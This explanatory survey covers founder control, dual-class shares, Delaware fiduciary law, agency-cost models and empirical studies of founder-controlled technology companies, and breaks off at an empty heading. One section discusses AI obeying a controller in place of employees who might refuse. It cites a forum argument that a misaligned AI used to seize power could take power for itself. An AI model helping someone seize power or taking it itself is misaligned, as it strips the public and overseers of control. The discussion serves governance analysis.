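# Founder control and single-person governance risk at technology companies that build or deploy AI

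## How one person comes to control a technology company

Founder control is the power of a founder, or a small founding group, to decide what a company does even when its other owners or its directors object. It is common among companies that build or deploy artificial intelligence. Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) lists Google's parent Alphabet, Facebook's parent Meta and the data-analysis company Palantir among companies with more than one class of shares, an arrangement that usually gives founders or insiders more votes than their financial stake alone would. Other founders own their companies privately, or have personal authority that directors are reluctant to challenge.

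Single-person governance risk is the risk that one person's error, bias, self-interest or absence determines what a company does because nobody inside can overrule that person. Lawyers and economists have argued about unequal shareholder voting rights for more than a century, mostly as a problem for investors. At a company whose software answers questions, ranks news or moderates posts, the founder's choices also affect people who own no shares.

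### Who decides what

A share normally carries a vote and a claim on the company's profits and value (the owner's cash-flow rights, or equity stake). Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, lets shareholders elect the directors and, in most cases, lets the holders of a majority of the votes remove them without giving a reason. Shareholders also vote on a few major events, such as a merger, a sale of substantially all the assets or a dissolution. Nearly all other decisions belong to the directors, who act together as the board and manage the business or direct the people who do. The board normally appoints and removes the officers, including the chief executive, who runs the company day to day.

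A person with most of the shareholder votes can replace directors who refuse an instruction. If that person is also the chief executive, the board must supervise someone who can dismiss it. Delaware law also allows a board to have only one director, as Twitter's did after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, and allows a company's charter to give one director more votes than the others.

Directors and officers owe the corporation and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act for someone else's benefit. The duty of care requires them to make informed and reasonably careful decisions. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests ahead of the company's. They do not owe these duties to users or the public. However, a company can become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law consider a stated public purpose and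 the people the company affects, along with shareholders' interests.

A controlling shareholder, a person or group with enough votes to elect the board and decide most shareholder votes alone, also has duties, but Delaware has narrowed them. According to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025), earlier case law held that a controller owed the corporation and its minority shareholders duties of care and loyalty much like a director's. In March 2025, the state legislature amended the statute so that controllers no longer owe damages for carelessness alone. They can still owe damages for disloyalty, bad faith, knowingly breaking the law, or improper personal gain.

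The amended statute also makes most deals between a controller and the company immune from suits over fiduciary duty if a committee of at least two disinterested directors approves them, disinterested shareholders approve them, or the terms are fair. A controller's buyout of the other shareholders is immune only if both the committee and the disinterested shareholders approve it, or if the terms are fair.

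These procedures depend on directors who can say no. An independent director is a board member with no material tie to the company or its management, and a board with enough of them should be able to set the chief executive's pay, question the strategy and find a replacement if necessary. According to Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a law firm's guide to the American listing rules, a director is not independent if, within the past three years, they worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve-month period, excluding directors' fees and some deferred pay.

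The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq independence tests measure a director's independence from management, and neither exchange disqualifies a director solely for owning a large stake. Independence from the controlling shareholder is a separate question, and under the Delaware Code, a director elected by the controller's votes is not considered partial for that reason alone.

### Shares with extra votes

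The best-known route to control is a dual-class structure, in which a company issues two or more classes of stock with different votes per share, usually one for the public and ten for insiders. Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder holds 100 with ten votes each, and the public holds 900 with one vote each. The founder then has 1,000 of the 1,900 votes, or 52.6%, while owning 10% of the equity. The gap between the founder's voting power and ownership, here 42.6 percentage points, is called the wedge.

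The stake a founder needs for a voting majority depends on how many votes each founder share carries. If each founder share carries *k* votes and every other share carries one, a founder who owns a fraction *f* of all shares has a majority when *kf* > 1 − *f*, or *f* > 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per founder share, the threshold is 1/11, about 9.1%. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, give the same result for a company with 1,000 shares, where 91 ten-vote shares cast 910 votes and the other 909 shares cast 909.

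| Votes per founder share | Founder's votes with 10% of the equity | Majority needs a stake just above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 30.8% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 52.6% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 69.0% | 4.8% |
| 70 | 88.6% | 1.4% |

Companies have used share structures like those in the table's bottom rows. Lyft and Pinterest went public with twenty-vote shares, and the games company Zynga gave its founder, Mark Pincus, seventy votes a share. Pincus held 63.5% of Zynga's votes with about 10% of its equity. His share of the votes was lower than the table implies because other early investors had seven-vote shares.

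Snap, the maker of Snapchat, went public in 2017 by selling shares with no votes. After the offering, its founders, Evan Spiegel and Bobby Murphy, held about 36% of the equity and 89% of the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that the two could reduce their combined stake to 2.8% of the equity and still outvote everyone else.

Selling shares does little to reduce a founder's control, because most charters turn a high-vote share into an ordinary one when an outsider buys it. For example, a founder might hold 40 ten-vote shares in a company whose other 60 shares have one vote each, which gives the founder 400 of 460 votes, or 87%. After selling half of those shares, the founder would still have 200 of 280 votes, or 71.4%. If the buyers kept ten votes a share, the founder would drop to 43.5% and lose the majority. Bebchuk and Kastiel found a conversion clause like this at 92% of the 122 controlled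 dual-class companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American stocks, in 2017.

A charter can also fix the founders' share of the vote, however much stock they own. Palantir's three founders hold, through a trust, a special class of stock that guarantees them at least 49.99% of the votes.

Founders had less bargaining power in the 1980s and 1990s. Venture capitalists often controlled the board after a few rounds of funding and brought in an experienced executive before the company went public. Aran and Pollman (2023), in *Ousted*, trace the change to lower start-up costs, more private funding and the example of Google, whose founders kept extra votes when they listed it in 2004. Dual-class companies made up 3% of stock market debuts that year. In 2017–2019, founder-controlled companies with two or more share classes made up 19% of debuts.

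### Private ownership

A founder who pays for the whole business owns all of it and needs no special shares to control it. Musk's purchase of Twitter put an existing company in much the same position. Once Twitter left the stock market, it no longer had public shareholders with votes, and the exchange's rules on boards no longer applied.

Private ownership alone does not put one person in charge. Most founders of technology start-ups raise money from venture capitalists, who bargain for board seats and for vetoes over decisions such as taking on debt, changing the charter or selling the company. Investors also release money in stages, and Aran and Pollman think the threat to withhold the next round often gives investors more influence than their votes do. This threat constrains a founder whose start-up needs cash every eighteen months more than one whose start-up is profitable.

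Single-person governance risk is highest when a company has a sole owner, because no one inside has the standing to refuse the owner. The usual measure of investor protection does not capture this risk. It is based on the wedge between a person's share of the votes and their share of the losses, and there is no wedge when one person has all the votes and bears all the losses.

### Authority without a majority

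A shareholder can control a company with well under half the votes. On the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance, one speaker called 51% an absolute lock but said that a holder with around 30% has effective control. Turnout explains much of this. Small investors vote less often than institutions, so a large holder's share of the votes cast can exceed its share of the stock, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Shareholder Voting Power* (2026) points out. If one person owns 30% of the shares and four-fifths of the other shares vote, that person can win with less than a quarter of those other votes.

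Reputation can help a person control a company without owning most of its shares. Musk owned 21.9% of Tesla when its board agreed in 2018 to a pay package worth about $56 billion. In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), the Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled the award and held that Musk had controlled at least that transaction. The judge reasoned partly that Musk was a "Superstar CEO" whom people regarded as critical to the company, according to Business Law Today's *Del. Court of Chancery Orders Rescission of Musk's $55.8B Tesla Compensation Plan*.

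In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Elon Musk's Tesla pay package. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Tesla Compensation Package* (O'Connell, 2025) reports that the justices agreed that cancellation was the wrong remedy but disagreed on whether Musk was liable. The ruling is therefore weak authority on whether a fifth of the votes and a strong reputation amount to control.

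For newer cases, Delaware's 2025 amendments largely settle when a minority shareholder counts as controlling. A shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board now qualifies only with at least a third of the votes and enough managerial authority to match a majority holder's power. Musk's 21.9% would fall short. *Influence Without Control* (2026) describes the amendments as turning control from something judges find afterwards into something companies can design in advance. The amendments also leave a gap for control by contract. Delaware lets a company sign away much of its board's authority to a shareholder, and *Contract Rights and Control* (2025) objects that the new definition considers only the power to elect directors.

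Whatever legal distinctions apply, directors who believe the company would collapse without its chief executive will hesitate to oppose that person, even one who holds 5% of the votes or none. Sam Altman had no controlling stake in OpenAI when its board dismissed him in 2023, yet he returned as its head within days.

Aran and Pollman collect cases of founders who stepped down under pressure although they held a substantial or even controlling share of the votes. Poor results, legal trouble, angry employees and personal strain all contributed. A founder can decide that staying would be worse than leaving. But these pressures tend to build only after the damage has begun to show, and some founders outlast them or return later.

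### What a controlled company may skip

American stock exchanges relax their rules for controlled companies, which are listed companies in which one holder has more than half the votes for directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or a fully independent committee to set executives' pay, and it does not have to leave the choice of board candidates to independent directors.

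As Weil sets out, a controlled company's directors must still meet without management present. Its audit committee must have at least three members, all independent, who take no consulting fees from the company. That committee hires and dismisses the outside auditor, and it or another independent body of the board reviews deals between the company and its insiders. A controlled company with nine board seats could therefore have three independent directors and fill the other six seats with the founder's colleagues.

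The audit committee is a real safeguard against false accounts and contracts that favor insiders, but a poor one against bad product decisions. Its required purposes on the New York Stock Exchange include overseeing the financial statements, the auditors and the company's compliance with law, so a harmful but lawful change to a chatbot gives it no obvious reason to meet. A controlled company may choose to keep a majority of independent directors, but they still need the controller's votes to stay on the board.

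### Where the risk comes from and who bears it

The four sources of single-person governance risk are error, bias, self-interest and absence. A founder with no bad motive can misjudge how a model will behave, and an engineer who saw the flaw has nobody else to appeal to. Bias can be just as sincere, as when a founder takes a political opinion for common sense and steers a product towards it without expecting to make money. Self-interest covers the private benefits of control, which are gains the controller does not share with other shareholders, from favourable contracts with the founder's other companies to influence over public debate. Absence, which is easy to overlook, causes decisions to be delayed or go wrong because no one else has authority to make them when the founder falls ill, dies or is busy elsewhere. Reuters reported in May 2026 that some investors doubted whether Musk could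 give enough time to each of several companies.

Fiduciary law addresses self-interest more directly than error or bias, through the duty of loyalty. Error rarely leads to liability because courts usually defer to honest business decisions, and since 2025 controlling shareholders have not been liable for damages for such errors. Bias without a personal stake is even harder to challenge in court.

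A controller's choices can harm two groups. Other shareholders lose when those choices reduce the company's value or divert part of it, but they at least knew who had the votes when they invested, and they can sell their shares if the company is listed. Users and the public may lose accurate information, privacy or safety, and they have no vote and no claim under fiduciary law. Some scholars whom Aran and Pollman cite treat harm to this second group as a separate problem. Jeffrey Gordon writes of "public" agency costs, meaning unaccountable power in social and political life. Vittoria Battocletti, Luca Enriques and Alessandro Romano would limit dual-class shares at firms large enough to impose costs on the whole economy.

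A company's decisions can harm the public without harming shareholders, and the reverse. A feed that keeps people scrolling may enrich every shareholder and leave users worse off. A founder who holds back a dangerous model may cost investors a great deal of money but benefit the public. A founder with a secure majority of the votes is better placed to do this than a chief executive who fears the next quarter's results. This is the public-interest version of the usual defence of founder control, and it depends heavily on who the founder is.

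### Decisions that one person may settle

The law reserves mergers and dissolutions for a shareholder vote, but it makes no such provision for product decisions, and a board may leave them entirely to the chief executive. At an AI company or an online platform, they include:

- whether and when to release a model, and whether a worrying test result delays the launch;
- which safeguards to build, such as training a model to refuse help with weapons, and when to loosen them;
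- what goes into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot before any user's question;
- how the ranking algorithm, the software that decides which posts a user sees and in what order, weighs one kind of post against another;
- which posts and accounts the platform removes, and which it lets back.

Outsiders can observe some of these choices far more easily than others. A politician who is suspended from a platform will complain the same day. A new weight in a ranking algorithm may affect many more people, but none of them can detect the change from their own screen.

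## What theory predicts when control is separated from ownership

A founder who controls a company but owns a tenth of it bears only a tenth of the financial loss from a bad decision. The founder may still gain overall if the decision also brings a private benefit. Economists use the term agency costs for what investors lose when the decision-maker's interests differ from theirs. Theories of founder control weigh these costs against the advantages of letting a founder carry out a plan that investors might have stopped.

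### How a smaller stake changes the choice of project

Bebchuk, Kraakman and Triantis (2000), in *Stock Pyramids, Cross-Ownership, and Dual Class Equity*, calculated how the temptation grows as the founder's stake shrinks. In their model, nobody can remove the controller, who owns a fraction *a* of the equity and must choose between two projects, X and Y. Each project has a total value V, which consists of a private benefit B for the controller alone and cash, V − B, for all shareholders. Project Y has the higher total value, but project X has the larger private benefit. The controller gets all of the private benefit and a fraction *a* of the cash, and so prefers X when

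*a*(V_X − B_X) + B_X > *a*(V_Y − B_Y) + B_Y.

Rearranging the terms gives

V_Y − V_X < ((1 − *a*)/*a*) × ΔB,

where ΔB is the extra private benefit from X, or B_X − B_Y. The left side is the value lost by choosing X. The right side is the limit on the loss that the controller will accept, counted across all shareholders.

| Controller's equity stake | (1 − *a*)/*a* | Limit on accepted loss when ΔB is 3% of X's value |
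|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 3.0% |
| 42% | 1.38 | 4.1% |
| 13% | 6.69 | 20.1% |
| 10% | 9.00 | 27.0% |
| 5% | 19.00 | 57.0% |

The 50% and 10% rows come from Bebchuk and colleagues' example. The 42% row corresponds to Elon Musk's position at SpaceX after it went public in June 2026. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) puts his stake at about 42% of the equity and his voting power at more than 80%.

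Suppose project X is worth $100 million, including a $3 million private benefit to the controller, and project Y is worth $120 million, all in cash. A controller with 10% of the equity gets $12.7 million from X ($9.7 million in cash plus the private benefit) and $12 million from Y. By choosing X, the controller gains $0.7 million and costs the other shareholders $20.7 million. A controller with half the equity would get $51.5 million from X and $60 million from Y, so they would choose Y.

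The loss a controller would accept rises faster and faster as their equity stake falls. Going from 50% to 49% raises the multiple in the table from 1 to 1.04, while going from 10% to 9% raises it from 9 to 10.1. The controller's share of the votes does not affect the multiple, as long as it is large enough to make control secure. The wedge alone is therefore a poor guide to the temptation. A founder with 80% of the votes and 42% of the equity has the same 38-point wedge as a founder with 51% of the votes and 13% of the equity, but the second would accept a loss almost five times as large.

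The same multiple applies to decisions about the company's size. If an asset gives the controller a private benefit equal to 5% of its value, a controller with half the equity will sell it only for at least 5% more than it is worth, while one with a tenth will require at least 45% more. Bebchuk and colleagues therefore expect companies whose controllers have small stakes to hoard cash and grow into conglomerates. The multiple also applies to a sale of the whole company where the law entitles every shareholder to the same terms. A controller with 20% of the equity and private benefits worth a quarter of the company would turn down a buyer who could almost double its value. Bebchuk and Kastiel expect similar distortions when controllers with small stakes decide whether to remain chief executive and where to send opportunities and talented people.

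How often controllers make such choices depends on the projects available and on what restrains them. Bebchuk and colleagues name two restraints, reputation and law. Investors charge more to fund a controller who has exploited shareholders, and courts can penalise some self-serving deals. Both restraints can weaken. Reputation matters less at a very profitable company, which seldom needs new investors, and Delaware loosened its rules on controllers in 2025.

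In a comment published with the chapter, the finance professor Dennis Sheehan suggested that the costs might be large in principle but small in practice. Majority owners often held 60% to 80% of the stock when 50.1% was enough for control, and Sheehan saw little systematic evidence that those in the United States exploited other shareholders. But the formula predicts little distortion from owners with stakes that large. Sheehan also thought that new investors in dual-class companies probably paid a low enough price to protect themselves. Adams and Ferreira still consider the evidence on firm value inconclusive. Even if a low share price compensates investors for expected losses, it doesn't compensate the company's users.

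### Influence as a private benefit

At a 100% stake, the formula predicts no loss of value, which seems to make a sole owner the safest kind of controller. However, "value" in the model includes the controller's private benefit. If S is the cash that each project produces, the controller's choice comes down to whether

ΔB > *a* × (S_Y − S_X).

In other words, controllers take the private benefit whenever it is worth more to them than their own share of the cash it costs.

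Suppose the sole owner of a platform can run it neutrally and earn $100 million, or tilt it towards the owner's politics and earn $80 million. An owner who values the influence at $30 million will tilt the platform. Under the model, this is efficient because the total value to the owner is $110 million instead of $100 million. If the tilt also does $40 million of harm to the public, the total falls to $70 million, but the owner's calculation stays the same because the formula doesn't include harm to people outside the company.

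Selling shares makes influence cheaper for the person who keeps control. The sole owner pays the full $20 million for the tilt, but a controller with 10% of the equity pays $2 million and the other shareholders pay $18 million. Likewise, a founder who cares about safety and owns a tenth of the company bears a tenth of the cost of holding back a dangerous model.

In *The Structure of Corporate Ownership*, Demsetz and Lehn (1985) used the term "amenity potential" for the satisfaction, apart from profit, that owners can get from shaping what a company produces. They expected it to matter most in professional sports and the mass media, where some owners might accept lower profits to win the World Series or to believe that they were influencing public opinion, whether or not they were.

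Demsetz and Lehn found that, among 511 large American companies, being in the media or sports industry helped explain how concentrated a company's ownership was. This evidence is indirect. They had no systematic measure of amenity potential, the non-financial benefit an owner gets from controlling a company, and considered it a more speculative explanation than the others they tested. They also noted that share prices rose at three companies shortly after their dominant owners died, by 25% at Disney, 42% at Gulf and Western and 22% at Chock Full O'Nuts. Financial commentators had blamed the earlier low prices on the owners' personal preferences, such as Walt Disney's policy of keeping many of the company's films off television. Three selected cases cannot establish a pattern, but they illustrate how an owner's preferences might lower a company's share price.

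Prestige is a related benefit. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Private Benefits of Control* (2024) cites the former Delaware judge Leo Strine, who described ownership of a culturally prominent business as a way to spend time with athletes, models and pop stars.

In *Family Control of Firms and Industries*, Villalonga and Amit (2010) found that families in a large sample of American companies were more likely to keep control both where amenity potential was high and where profits took a long time to arrive. The second finding fits a more favourable view of why founders want control.

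### The founder's vision

Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, argue that a founder may want control for a reason that benefits every shareholder. The founder sincerely believes that a plan will earn more than the market rate of return, but investors cannot fully check that belief because it rests partly on intuition or on information that competitors could copy. The plan will take years and probably suffer setbacks. Investors cannot easily tell whether a setback comes from bad luck, a bad idea or a bad manager, so they may dismiss the founder or close a business that would have succeeded. A founder with secure control can carry on, and if the plan works, all shareholders profit in proportion to their stakes.

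Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first company and closed it after he insisted on perfecting the car's design before starting production. At his second company, investors replaced him with Henry Leland after a similar dispute. Ford insisted on control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, which became an enormous success. But the second company also did well, as they acknowledge, building Ford's design under the name Cadillac. The story explains why founders want control but does not show that investors are wrong to refuse it.

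Google's founders used the same reasoning in a 2011 letter to shareholders. They wrote that the company took more than three years to ship its first Android phone and another three to give the system real momentum.

Goshen and Hamdani assume that nobody values control for its own sake. Demsetz and Lehn thought some owners would give up profit to influence public opinion, so this assumption is least plausible at companies that shape it. Goshen and Hamdani also define a vision as a plan to earn above-market returns, so their argument does not cover a founder who sacrifices profit for a political cause or for safety.

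Goshen and Hamdani's argument also gives little support to founders with small stakes. They favour companies with one vote per share, where a founder must own a large block to keep control. They rate the founder's freedom to pursue a vision as high under both this structure and dual-class shares, but agency costs as higher under the latter. They accept that investors who believe in a founder may still agree to give the founder extra votes, especially if the company is too big for the founder to afford a majority stake.

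A sincere founder can also be wrong, and Adams and Ferreira point out that any arrangement that protects founders with good judgement will also protect those with bad judgement. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (2025) describes one form bad judgement could take, a costly and fanciful plan that increases the founder's personal impact but exposes the company to excessive risk.

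Adams and Ferreira summarise a model by Chemmanur and Jiao (2012) in which giving a founder extra votes can help or harm a company. The founder chooses between a project that shows results quickly and a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. With ordinary shares, the risk of losing control pushes the founder towards the quick project. Extra votes remove that pressure, but they also let an untalented founder avoid hard work. In the model, founders with strong reputations choose extra votes in industries where long projects are worth the most. Investors can judge a founder only by past reputation, and a reputation earned in rockets or social networks may be a poor guide to judgement about AI.

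The balance can also shift as a company ages. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2019) compares the value of founders' investments in their own firms with agency costs over time. If the costs eventually outweigh the value, that supports sunset provisions, which end the extra votes after a set time or event.

### When separation makes a change of control easier

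Since founders can be wrong, companies need a way to replace them. *Unbundling Ownership and Control* (Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner, 2015) identifies conditions under which separating control from equity helps, even though dual-class shares appear to prevent companies from replacing founders.

In one model, a company has two important shareholders, an incumbent who runs it and a rival who might run it better. The company's value depends on the ability of whoever is in charge, and each of the two knows their own ability but not the other's. If control comes only with a large block of shares, the rival must buy those shares from the incumbent, who knows more about the company's value under current management. The incumbent can use this advantage to hold out for a higher price, and a deal that would have benefited both may fail.

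The problem disappears if control can change hands without a trade in shares. Both people state how able they are, and the one who gives the higher figure runs the company. Suppose the company is worth $100 million under the incumbent, who owns 30% of it, and $130 million under the rival. If the incumbent steps down but keeps the shares, their value rises from $30 million to $39 million. Neither person gains by exaggerating, because that could only put the weaker manager in charge of a company they both partly own.

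Ferreira and colleagues then add a minimum stake, *s*, for whoever runs the company, partly because a manager with little equity might divert profits. If the incumbent starts with a stake *r*, control can move on its own as long as *r* is between *s* and 1 − *s*. Outside that range, shares and money must change hands as well, and an efficient deal is possible only if the incumbent's stake is not too large. In an example where all levels of ability are equally likely, the limit is

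*r* ≤ (1 + √(1 − 4*s*/3))/2.

With a minimum stake of 10%, the incumbent can start with up to about 97% of the equity. With a minimum of 50%, the limit falls to about 79%. If the minimum is above two-thirds, no efficient deal is possible. Under the best deal, a departing incumbent receives shares as well as cash, and so benefits if the successor does well.

This result assumes that both people in the model care only about the value of their shares and any payment between them. Suppose the incumbent with 30% also enjoys a private benefit worth $10 million that ends on leaving. Staying is now worth $40 million and leaving $39 million, so the incumbent stays. An incumbent with a 10% stake would gain only $3 million in share value by leaving, so any private benefit worth more than that would be enough reason to stay. Ferreira and colleagues predict that a smaller stake makes a transfer of control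 easier, whereas Bebchuk and colleagues predict that it makes an incumbent with private benefits less likely to leave. How much a founder values control itself largely determines which prediction fits.

The model also assumes that people judge their own ability correctly. Founders who overrate themselves could answer honestly and still keep the job when they should not. It further requires the deal to be voluntary. Ferreira and colleagues expect their theory to apply best to companies with a few large shareholders and warn against using it to predict hostile bids or contested shareholder votes.

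Adams and Ferreira describe a related model by At, Burkart and Lee (2011) for companies with many small shareholders. In that model, non-voting shares make takeovers easier because a bidder can win control by buying fewer shares. This works only if enough votes are for sale, and a founder who holds most of them can refuse to sell.

Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka (2012), cited by Ferreira and colleagues, found some evidence that fits the theory. Among closely held companies that adopted dual-class shares, takeovers became substantially more likely when insiders sold equity but kept their votes. However, the insiders who sold may already have been planning to leave.

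Adams and Ferreira looked at how long chief executives stayed in office at American companies that went public between 2000 and 2025. They estimate that, in the ten years after listing, a chief executive could expect to serve 6.24 years at a dual-class company and 6.53 at a single-class one, a difference that is not statistically significant. Among founder chief executives, the gap was seven weeks and also not significant. These results count against the simple claim that extra votes keep chief executives in office. But a founder can give up the job and keep the votes, so the figures do not measure how often control changed hands.

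### Orders that no longer need willing employees

These theories take for granted that a company will carry out whatever its controller decides. In practice, employees must do the work, and they can object, stall, resign or inform outsiders. AI could weaken this check by doing the work instead. The concern is part of a wider debate about whether a small group could use AI to seize power, the subject of *AI-enabled coups*, which readers discussed on the online forum LessWrong. Applied to a company, the argument has five premises:

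1. A controller's order has no effect until someone or something carries it out.
2. Carrying it out now requires employees, some of whom may refuse or expose an order they consider wrong.
3. AI systems will become able to do those employees' work.
4. The systems will obey the controller.
5. Nobody else will gain a comparable power to refuse.

If all five hold, a founder with secure votes loses one of the few remaining restraints inside the company. In the earlier formula, employees who quit in protest add to the cash cost of project X, and automation removes that added cost.

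The check that employees provide can weaken well before AI replaces all of them. Suppose each employee needed for a project has an independent 1% chance of refusing to work on it or exposing it. With 200 employees, the chance that at least one does so is 87%, but with ten it is less than 10%. Real employees influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative. A smaller workforce could instead strengthen the check if the company still depends on a few specialists, because each would be harder to replace.

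One objection is that employees were never a reliable check. Many will follow orders to keep their jobs, and those who rebel may do so to support the leader, as in the staff revolt that helped return Sam Altman to OpenAI in 2023. Some important decisions also take only a handful of engineers to carry out, such as editing a chatbot's system prompt or changing a weight in a ranking algorithm, so automating that work removes little protection. Automation would matter more for projects that now need hundreds of people.

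The fourth premise is also open to doubt. Developers can train AI systems to refuse harmful orders, although this offers little protection if the controller can have them retrained. The systems might also be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their makers did not intend. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that a person who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, because humans could not easily keep it under control at the same time, and that this would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. The person giving the orders might therefore not stay in charge, but other people would be no safer.

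As for the fifth premise, courts, regulators and customers could still act against a company, though often only after the harm was done. Directors could require several people to approve sensitive instructions to AI systems and keep records that the chief executive cannot delete. But a founder who chooses the directors could choose ones who would do neither.

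## What statistical studies of founder-controlled companies found

Listed companies publish their accounts, their largest owners' votes and their directors' names, so economists have considerable data for testing theories of founder control. Most studies compare companies with dual-class shares to companies with one vote per share, to see whether they differ in market value, in how they spend money, or in how long their chief executives keep the job.

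### How common extra votes have become

According to Adams and Ferreira, about 10% of the American companies that went public in 2000 had shares with unequal votes, compared with about 35% of those that went public in 2025. Ritter (2026) gives figures of 6.6% and 41.1% in *Initial Public Offerings*.

Both counts use Ritter's database, from which Adams and Ferreira take each company's share structure. Ritter treats any company with two or more classes of shares as dual-class. Adams and Ferreira leave out "UP-C" companies, which combine a corporation with a partnership, often for tax reasons, and may have a second share class without giving a founder extra votes. Ritter's 2025 count has only 90 companies, 37 of them dual-class, so removing eight or nine UP-C companies would lower the dual-class share from 41% to 35%. Removing them cannot explain the difference in 2000, when Ritter's figure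 is the lower one. Adams and Ferreira also keep only companies they can match to accounting and share-price databases, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

Both counts show a steep rise, and technology companies account for much of it. Adams and Ferreira find that the proportion of venture-backed technology companies with dual-class stock rose from 5.3% in 2000–2012 to 38.8% in 2013–2025. The largest companies are the most likely to have shares with extra votes. In 2025, dual-class companies made up close to 95% of the market value of newly listed technology companies.

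Not all dual-class companies are founder-controlled. Adams and Ferreira cite a study by Field and Lowry (2022) of companies that listed between 1988 and 2017. Only about a third of the dual-class companies had a founder as chief executive or chair, and in nearly 60% the chief executive held less than a tenth of the votes. In about 22%, a parent company selling part of a subsidiary held the extra votes.

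### Value and the founder's stake

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick compiled a comprehensive list of American dual-class companies for 1995 to 2002. On average, insiders held about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. The researchers measured value by Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets, and adjusted it for industry. Q was higher where insiders owned more equity and lower where they had more votes.

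This correlation does not show that votes reduce value, because whatever led a company to adopt dual-class shares might also affect its price. Gompers and colleagues therefore used instruments, which are traits that help predict whether a company has dual-class shares but should not affect its value in any other way. One was whether the company was named after a person. With instruments, the effect of votes lost nearly all its statistical significance, while the effect of equity generally remained significant. Adams and Ferreira doubt that the instruments were valid. A company named after a person often still has a founder or family involved, which could affect its value directly.

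The link between insiders' equity and company value is still the study's most robust result. It agrees with the formula of Bebchuk and colleagues, in which the equity stake is what matters once control is secure. At about 40% of the dual-class companies, insiders had most of the votes but less than half the equity. In three of five tests on these companies, value rose significantly with the insiders' equity stake, although the instruments were weak.

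Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009) asked how outside shareholders lose money. They studied up to 503 dual-class companies between 1995 and 2003 and divided insiders' share of the votes by their share of the equity. Adams and Ferreira report four results. As the ratio rose:

- investors put a lower value on each extra dollar of cash the company held;
- the chief executive's pay increased;
- the share price reacted worse when the company announced that it was buying another business, and the company was less likely to abandon a deal that investors disliked;
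- large capital investments added less to shareholder value.

All four effects were stronger where insiders held more than half the votes, which makes this some of the most relevant evidence on secure control. But the ratio of insiders' votes to their equity can rise because they have more votes or because they own less equity. Insiders with 60% of the votes and 30% of the equity have a ratio of 2, which rises to 3 if their votes increase to 90% or their equity falls to 20%. Masulis and colleagues did not estimate the effects of votes and equity separately, so smaller equity stakes could explain all four results. They also did not correct for whatever led companies to choose dual-class shares, arguing that no credible instruments existed.

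### A premium that fades with age

The effect of extra votes may depend on a company's age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024), in *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation*, studied American companies that went public between 1980 and 2019, of which 695 were dual-class. They paired 563 of these with single-class companies in the same industry that had similar assets and profits and had listed within two years of them. At the end of the year of listing, average Q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for their partners, a premium of about 14%. After statistical controls, the dual-class companies' Q remained higher through the sixth year, but was about 0.2 lower than their partners' from the seventh year on.

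Only dual-class companies run by founders below the median age of 49 had the early premium, which was about 0.7 points of Tobin's Q. This fits Goshen and Hamdani's argument for protecting a founder's vision.

The later discount fits agency cost theory. Over the first eight years, insiders' average equity stake fell from 44% to 34%, but their voting power fell by only about two points, so the wedge between the two grew from 15 to 23 points. The discount in years seven and eight appeared mainly at companies where the wedge had widened. Few companies corrected this themselves, and only about 18% moved to a single class of shares within nine years.

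The average also combines companies that listed at a premium with companies that listed at a discount. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firms* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018), which describes an earlier draft of the research, reports that the premiums gradually disappeared over six to nine years but the discounts persisted. Some of the fading could be chance, since unusually high valuations tend to fall back towards normal, but chance alone should have narrowed the discounts too.

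Researchers can also compare a company's share price just before and after it changes its voting structure. Kim and Michaely (2019) collected data on 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015. When young companies introduced extra votes, their shares gained about 3.5% relative to the return otherwise expected, but mature companies lost value. When mature companies abolished extra votes, their shares gained 4.4%, while young companies saw no gain. However, managers choose when to make these changes and may do so when they expect investors to react well.

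Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025) studied two changes imposed on Belgian dual-class companies. The stock exchange began marking them with asterisks, and in 1934 parliament abolished the structure. Companies that had adopted extra votes after they were founded, mostly after listing, lost a great deal of value when the asterisks appeared and gained when the ban came. The asterisks did not affect companies that had extra votes from the start, and the ban lowered their value slightly. The pattern resembles the American one, but Adams and Ferreira warn that the study does not account for share prices moving together on the same day, which can make results look more certain than they are.

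Not every study finds an early premium. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008) examined 2,622 companies that listed between 1990 and 1998 and found that the 253 with dual-class shares traded at lower prices relative to earnings than the others from the start. Adams and Ferreira suggest that the mix of companies may explain the discount, because dual-class listings in the 1990s included many subsidiaries and few founder-led technology companies.

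Shares that trade at a lower price can still return as much as others, or more. In Ritter's data on listings from 1980 to 2024, shares in dual-class companies returned an average of 29.5% over the three years after their first day of trading, against 18.0% for single-class companies. Among technology companies, the figures were 42.7% and 19.7%. A few very successful companies can pull up these averages, and three years is too short to include the discount that Cremers and colleagues found in later years.

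### How long chief executives stay

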